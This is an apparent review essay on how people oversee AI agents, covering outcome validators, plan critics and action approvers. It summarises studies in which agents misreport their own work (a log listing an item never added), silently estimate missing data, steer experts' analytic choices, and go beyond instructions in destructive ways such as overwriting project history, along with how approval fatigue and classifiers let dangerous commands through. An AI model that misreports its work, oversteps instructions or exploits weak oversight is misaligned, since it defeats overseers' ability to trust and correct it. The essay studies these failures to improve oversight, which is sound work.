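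Success varied widely with the defect and the person. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing a validator should therefore care more about whether the person could have done the work themselves than about how often they use agents.

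Feedback may help people validate results. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but when they did, they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain part of the gain, and extra caution after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly.

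Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. A manager would learn more by asking validators what they tested than by asking how sure they are.

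The study compared people with checks that could not catch these defects, so it leaves open whether a stronger automated check would have done better than people. The task description stated each requirement, and each defect was in a single short function, so a current model told to write a test for every requirement might well find most of the defects. It would help less with requirements that nobody had written down.

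### Showing validators what the agent did

If validators often fail because they don't know where to look, a better display of the agent's work might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of Microsoft's agent prototype, Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

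In the initial study, participants used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the agent's log showed three items added to an online food order when the agent had added two, and the participant believed the log.

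The researchers then compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the steps, a text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different questions, which may account for some of the difference. But participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most.

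For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant step. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

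The new display cut the average time to correctly identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. It also raised people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the old display to 4.8. The size of this increase in confidence is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

The display did not improve detection, possibly because the researchers, who wrote its annotations by hand, based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, so a validator who relied on the ticks was trusting the agent. A display that drew its ticks from fixed rules or a separate model would give validators independent evidence, though the studies did not test one.

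In the same studies, participants' ideas of a correct answer were personal and changed as they worked, so a judge would have to ask them what they wanted. One accepted a list with five of the six relevant recipes as good enough. Aquarium tickets cost different amounts on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. No test written beforehand could have settled which was right. An agent could have asked them, and several participants wanted it to ask more questions.

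### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, by contrast, the client can write down exactly what they want. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than any human validator could read, but Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

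The next day, Lean's users and the contributors to Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four points:

1. *The statement of the hypothesis is correct.* The statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
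3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib and found that they matched.
4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's own checking program accepted it, as did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

Only the first point required people to judge what the mathematics means, and software checked the rest. Sutherland (2026) used an AI agent, Claude Code, to run the checks and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and one independent program accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. The checks also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author add axioms, so a dishonest or careless author could assume the conclusion.

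None of these programs can check whether a statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. Suppose someone stated the hypothesis only for non-trivial zeros within 10 units of the horizontal axis. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be true and fairly easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and only a reader who compared the statement with the real hypothesis would see that it left out every non-trivial zero.

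The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was well protected against this kind of error. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported the statement in Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so its writers had no proof to fit it to. The release also contained results about Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. These had weaker protection because, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, their statements came from the release itself, so readers had to examine them from scratch.

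The website removes one clause at a time and works out what else the altered statement would cover. Two of the statements about L-functions use a strict inequality, "greater than" rather than "at least". Without it, they would be false because they would also cover genuine zeros that lie elsewhere. Lean can prove that these zeros exist, but a person had to know why to question the inequality.

A company can examine its own tests in a similar way, by deliberately violating one requirement at a time and seeing whether any test fails. If the hiring model ignores part-time work and every test still passes, a validator has found a requirement that someone must check by hand or write a test for.

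## People as critics of an agent's plan

A plan critic examines what an agent intends to do before it starts. In the hiring example, the agent might propose the following plan:

1. Collect five years of applications and mark each applicant as hired or not hired.
2. Delete names and gender, and convert each job history into years of experience.
3. Set aside a random fifth of the applications for testing.
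4. Train several models on the rest to predict who was hired.
5. Deliver the model that predicts best on the applications set aside.

A critic might question the goal, because "hired" may not mean "suitable". They might also question the assumption that recruiters read every application, or the decision to test the model on a random fifth when the company will use it on future applicants.

But a critic has less to look at than an outcome validator does. This plan doesn't mention part-time jobs, so a critic who wanted them to count as experience would have to think of them unprompted.

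### Would it work, is it permitted, and is it wanted?

These are three separate questions about a plan, and they differ in how much a machine can settle.

| Question | In the hiring example | What a machine can check | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Will any unseen applications be left for testing? | Whether each step has what it needs and the last one reaches the goal | An accurate description of the steps and the data |
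| Is it permitted? | May the model use applicants' ages? | Whether the plan breaks a written rule | The rules, and a decision where they are unclear |
| Is it what the person wants? | Does the company want more people like those it hired before? | Whether the plan fits the preferences someone has stated | The preferences |

A plan can be workable and lawful but still not what people want. For example, if recruiters hope to find good applicants they used to overlook, a model that accurately predicts their past choices won't help them.

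In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design in which a language model generates a plan and separate programs called critics test it. If a critic finds a fault, the system sends the objection back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes. People describe the problem and state their preferences, but they don't have to take part in every round.

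The most important critics are sound verifiers, which never accept a plan that would fail according to their description of the world. That description lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. For example, testing a model requires a trained model and some applications that were not used to train it. If an agent planned to train on every application and then test, the verifier would find no unused applications left for the test and reject the plan. Its reliability would not decline as it checked more plans.

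The verifier's guarantee covers only what the description includes. A verifier for the hiring plan would accept "hired" as the outcome to predict unless someone had written a condition about what the label measures. The verifier can replace a person who checks whether the steps fit together, but a person still has to decide what the steps should achieve.

*A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies credited language models with planning when a person had kept prompting until the model produced an acceptable plan. The person was then doing the hard part of planning, which is resolving conflicts between steps. A test of plan critics could instead overstate the person's contribution, because a plan might improve just from another attempt. Researchers could check this by comparing a person's criticism with a bare instruction to try again.

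The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves dates from February 2024, and newer models have overturned much of it. Later that year, Kambhampati's own group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of a standard set of block-stacking puzzles that earlier models had mostly failed, but only about 53% when the researchers disguised the wording. By August 2026, some companies had agents working overnight and returning finished code in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

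People therefore have much less reason to check that every plan is workable. A verifier is still valuable where failure has serious consequences and someone can describe the actions precisely, because even a planner that is nearly always right can get a particular plan wrong. Better planning is less help in determining what the person wants. A newer model may predict common preferences well or generate good questions, but it can't infer a preference that nobody has expressed and its records don't reveal.

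### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but the figures don't measure how many bad plans people catch.

The table gives two invented cases in which users reject 390 of 1,000 plans.

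| | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who recognise bad plans | 340 of 400 | 50 of 600 | 85% | 8% |
| Users who can't tell the difference | 20 of 50 | 370 of 950 | 40% | 39% |

The rejection rate is 39% in both cases, although the second group's choices are no better than random. The 3% figure is just as ambiguous. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, 30 rejections could include all of them or none. Anthropic measured the catch rate for single actions by planting dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, but it reports no such test for plans.

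Permission requests and plan reviews also differ in ways unrelated to attention. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A plan gives people more to disagree with. They may also reject it because reading it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for, in which case the review is useful even though the agent made no mistake.

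### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial in October 2026, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, analyse data with Claude Code. All 50 had passed a test on the subject, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

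The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Reaching an answer required four choices about method. Each had two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

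| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare how much enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels, adjusting for differences between the farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

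Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the recommendation. For example, if the service raised yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 4%, yield relative to costs would rise by only about 1%. The service would then pass the board's test on yield per hectare but fail it on yield relative to costs.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

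Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. More experience, education or self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

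The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, and that effect was not statistically significant. But the earlier choices strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

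When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Their memory of their choices was mostly accurate, and over half felt that the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the others. A manager who read only the analysts' explanations would have had little sign that the agent had settled the main questions.

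### What the analysts failed to contribute

Both options in the trial were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent every time made no error. Similarly, participants in the US hiring experiment chose between equally good candidates. The trial therefore does not show that experts approve bad plans. Analysts might have resisted more if the agent had proposed a plainly wrong method.

The analysts rarely contributed a judgement of their own. For 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of cases, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and KIberblick reports that many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. If someone sees little difference between two reasonable options, accepting a suggestion is an easy way to get on with the work.

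Yet the choices mattered to the board. Whether to give large farms more weight and whether to include costs in productivity depend mainly on what the cooperative wants to know, while the method of comparison is more a matter for statisticians. An agent could have asked the board the first two questions in plain language, and a farmer on the board might well have had firm views. The analysts had no such stake, were new to the subject, and didn't know the preferences of the client they were standing in for. The child-protection workers reviewed better when they had information their tool lacked, but these analysts had almost no such information.

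The trial also has limits that make 86% a poor guide to ordinary work. It used one task with synthetic data, nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the agent was instructed to argue for one side. The researchers registered their analysis plan before the results were in, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

Even an agent that isn't assigned a side can strongly favor certain options. One such agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies use the same model, their analyses may therefore agree because of the model's defaults, and readers could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

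In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, researchers gave agents a belief but didn't ask for any particular result. The agents tried various analyses and tended to choose final ones that fitted the belief. This is a reason to have a person approve the method before the agent sees any results, since a plan written afterwards may just justify the result the agent prefers. People are no more neutral, though. The paper cites a case in which researchers who opposed immigration tended to find that it reduced support for the welfare state, while those who favoured it tended to find the opposite in the same data.

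### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (six of 11) had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6% (three of 50) of those done with the agent. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if the two groups were equally likely to make such errors. But according to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the coin flips, which put similar analysts on both sides of each choice.

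Removing the agent is an unattractive way to restore independent judgement, because the company might get analyses that reflected its analysts' own views but contained many more mistakes. It would be better to keep the agent's help with the statistics and get the preferences from the people who have them.

The researchers propose that agents give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also want software to show decision points as work proceeds, and organisations to decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and allow time for it. KIberblick adds that users can write down which way they lean before prompting the agent, and record which alternatives they examined themselves.

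The trial did not test these remedies, because its agent always argued for one side. Asking for the user's view first seems likely to help only users who have one, and the 60% who switched suggest that even they may abandon it after the agent replies. If users wrote their view down first, others could at least see that it had changed. Giving both arguments should help more people, but an agent that prefers one side could still make the argument for that side stronger.

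Turner wants analysts to explain how their conclusions would change under alternatives, and an agent can do much of that work. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses. If the service clears the board's threshold in all 16, the choices need little discussion. If it clears the threshold only when the analysis ignores operating costs, the board has to decide whether to include them. The critic could then concentrate on the choices that affect the decision.

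### Writing a better plan and criticising someone else's

The skin-cancer experiment by Richter and colleagues seems at first to show that experts are good at criticizing agents' plans. The experiment compared models built by two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, with three models designed by experts and with the decisions of a panel of dermatologists. Each agent did 28 runs. The test used 656 images, balanced between light and dark skin.

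The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a harmless one. A perfect model scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. Every model the agents built scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists. The experts' models were also more accurate than the agents' and had smaller differences in AUC between skin tones. The researchers call their results preliminary.

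A good critic might have caught some of the agents' faults by reading the plan. Richter and colleagues found that when the instructions said only "Be fair towards skin tone", MLZero gave different weights to cancerous and harmless images. This does nothing specifically for dark skin, though it can sound like a fairness measure in a summary. When the instructions suggested remedies, AIDE's programs often gave more weight to images of the rarer skin tones. Even so, the models' AUC for the darkest skin was often close to that of guessing, and reweighting could not make up for that.

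Unlike the agents, the experts decided when to stop training all three of their models based on both overall accuracy and the gap between skin tones. The fairest model was also trained on a version of the data from which researchers had removed duplicate and poor-quality images. A critic who suggested these changes might have improved the agents' models considerably.

But nobody showed the agents' plans to an expert, so the experiment shows only that experts wrote better plans. Writing and criticising plans draw on some of the same knowledge, and the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* found more silent defects than beginners. But the tasks differ, and an expert who would remove duplicates from their own data might not notice that someone else's plan leaves out this step, especially if the rest of it looks competent.

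The detailed instructions come closest to a test of criticism, and they did not make the models fairer. This suggests that general advice given in advance may not help, but a critic who had read the plan could be much more specific. Researchers could test such criticism by giving the same plan to an expert and a language model, having the agent revise the plan in response to each review, and comparing the finished models.

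### Planning together

A person can also help write the plan, as users of Magentic-UI do when they edit its steps before accepting them. *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, tested a similar arrangement with 248 people, who worked with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. However, plans that merely looked plausible easily led participants to misjudge how much to trust the agent.

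Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people tended to decide what to build while the agent decided how. People who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often, perhaps because they gave better instructions, noticed more problems, or chose tasks that suited the agent.

That division works only if the "how" contains no hidden decisions about the "what". In the farming trial, choosing a measure of productivity looked like a technical detail but could determine whether the cooperative kept its advisory service. A plan that lists only the agent's steps may leave out such a choice. To criticise the plan properly, a person needs to see the options the agent rejected and what difference they would have made.

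## People as approvers of single actions

An action approver allows or blocks an agent's actions one at a time, just before the agent takes them. While building the hiring model, the agent might ask to read a folder of applications, install a statistics package, delete some temporary files and email 400 applicants. Of the types of control that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares, only this one pauses the agent until a person decides.

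In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day, and most are harmless. Approving actions is the most repetitive role for reviewers, so it is a hard test of the second premise, that people keep their advantage when the checking is routine.

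### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic ran such a test before making auto mode the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026. In auto mode, a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls it a classifier, though it follows written instructions much as an LLM judge does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes its design. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not its explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions more carefully. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

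In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither did.

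| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or one extra command for about every 175 sessions. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, but the commands that got past the classifier may also have looked less alarming to people. Each of these sessions contained a dangerous command, which real sessions rarely do.

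Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the dangerous command's position, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers with long and short sessions. Even early in a session, testers blocked a much smaller share of dangerous commands than the classifier did.

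### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and a wrong answer harmed nobody. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a miss feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. Developers protecting their own work might do better, though they also have deadlines and, unlike the testers, don't think anyone is watching.

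People know best what they asked for, but the dangerous commands also gave them no chance to use that knowledge. Anthropic had earlier tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% (about nine). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who read the approval request would know they hadn't agreed to that. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch such actions in their own work, though nobody knows how many they let through.

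Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers blocked safe commands, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to interrupt. If they blocked 3% of safe commands, which is the share of all permission requests that Claude Code users reject, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8. The classifier's would be about 3.9 if it wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, as it did in a test on 10,000 actions by employees' agents. But if the testers blocked only one safe command in 10,000, their d′ would be 2.6, and much of their poor result would come from a very high threshold for objecting.

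Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and how severe the harm was, from 0 for something the user could easily undo to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

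These percentages cover only sessions that a safety system flagged, so they don't show how common serious harm was in either mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Then about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

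None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to change the default, but more careful testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. The experiment is strong evidence that people answering a stream of requests miss most obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence about a person who approves one important action a week. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

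### Why attention fades

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August one. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because people may approve out of habit, tiredness or the need to keep working.

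Faults are rare, which is a large part of the problem. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage detect a smaller share of them when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When weapons are rare, people more readily decide that nothing is there, so they miss more weapons, raise fewer false alarms and finish sooner. A tester who had answered 50 requests before the dangerous one was in much the same position, because at most one request in 51 was a target.

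Repeated requests add to this, as do requests that give the approver little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

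Sometimes even a full description of an action would not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. The hiring agent might ask to copy applicants' addresses into a file called "summary" and, an hour later, to upload "summary" to a shared website. Both requests look reasonable to a reviewer who no longer remembers the first when the second arrives.

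Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, which was not a significant difference.

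Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits and can't show cause and effect. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data.

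Users are subject to automation bias as well as fatigue. After an agent has made 50 sensible requests, its user has good reason to expect the next to be sensible too, and checking it takes time away from the user's own work.

### How overseeing an agent can wear people down

People may also lose the skills that checking requires. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in a 1983 article, *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine does most of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which is when skill and knowledge matter most.

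In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's steps, and that the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign of accuracy. They also argue that users become worse at recognising mistakes because they do less of the underlying work themselves, and that beginners may never learn to recognise them.

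If developers train agents using approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and those approvals come from tired users, agents will learn to produce whatever tired users accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This would make agents harder to oversee, even though nobody intended it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, which fall into six groups:

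| Type of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's; the software requires explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Better choice of decisions | Set limits within which the agent may act freely; group related actions for one review; automate checks that need no judgement |
| Monitoring | Watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same; plant known errors; audit past decisions |
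| Training | Have reviewers regularly do the work without AI; teach them to notice when their attention is slipping |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving; drop output targets that discourage scrutiny |

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a document is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out. Another is that better explanations would solve the problem, but they respond that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. A third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They doubt that training on users' preferences can achieve this, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers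 that make them less sceptical.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, and its evidence is uneven. The decline within a session fits Anthropic's results well. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and no study has followed approvers for years. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. Some of them may therefore be moving their attention to where it is more useful rather than becoming less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know their employer times them can simply wait before clicking.

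### Writing the rules in advance

If people approve too readily in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the US who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what anyone had asked for.

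One group was asked to approve every action. Another was asked only about actions that a model passed on to them. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decides | People | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
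| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passes some actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with rules did worst. After adjustment, their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group who had to approve every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

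The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions to the moment of action. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and only 15 ran automatically. For reading private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" would not have interfered with the day's tasks, since none required the assistant to read any, but people couldn't have known that in advance, and "ask" must have seemed the cautious option.

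Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted everything outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many people would be glad of that call, and 88% of participants who had to review every action allowed it. Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted preferences that participants had stated for some actions before the session. Under "ask" rules, participants were asked about 56 unrequested actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

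In the group with the model, the weakness was instead the human approval step. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the tasks required. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, but also three useful actions. The flagged actions went to people for approval, and they approved 46% of the unrequested ones. This was a single set of decisions on one scripted day, so it is weak evidence of how reliable such a model would be in general.

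People who reviewed every action in Yan's study still blocked 60% of the faults, compared with 14% in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different people, tasks and faults, but the contrast fits the explanations above. A session in Yan's study had only 18 requests, seven of which were faults, and each request described its effect in plain language.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

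An approver can also watch an agent continuously and stop it when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data or a false claim that an offer is about to end. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue or skip it to show disagreement.

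People avoided more manipulation when overseeing the agent on 10 of the 16 sites, the same amount on four and less on two. Averaged over the sites, the avoidance rate rose from 72% to 85%. Much of the credit belongs to the agent, however. When Tang and colleagues had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Averaging the published rates separately for these two sets gives the following:

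| Sites | Operator without a supervisor | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Avoided the manipulation | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | Stopped to ask the user | 33% | 54% |

On the 11 sites, a supervisor only had to let the agent carry on. The other five included pre-ticked boxes, confusingly worded questions and registration forms that looked compulsory. People overseeing the agent did better on these five than people working alone, perhaps because a pause made them look again, but they still gave in almost half the time. Only about 10 to 12 people saw each site in each condition, so these percentages are rough.

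Even the improvement may overstate how well people spotted the manipulation. Supervisors often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and these stops counted as avoiding the trap. All 16 sites contained a trap, so the study didn't measure how often the same people would have stopped an agent on an honest site. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone.

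Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people look only at what the agent is doing. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product and they "did not even see other ones". Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and several missed actions while switching between its written plan and the web page. Agents have changed a lot since 2025, and newer ones may resist more of these designs or explain themselves better, but a faster agent would give its supervisor less time to look around the page.

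### Planting faults to keep reviewers alert

If people miss faults because faults are rare, one remedy is to show them more faults. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Airports also use the results to identify screeners who need more training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) raises the concern that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective.

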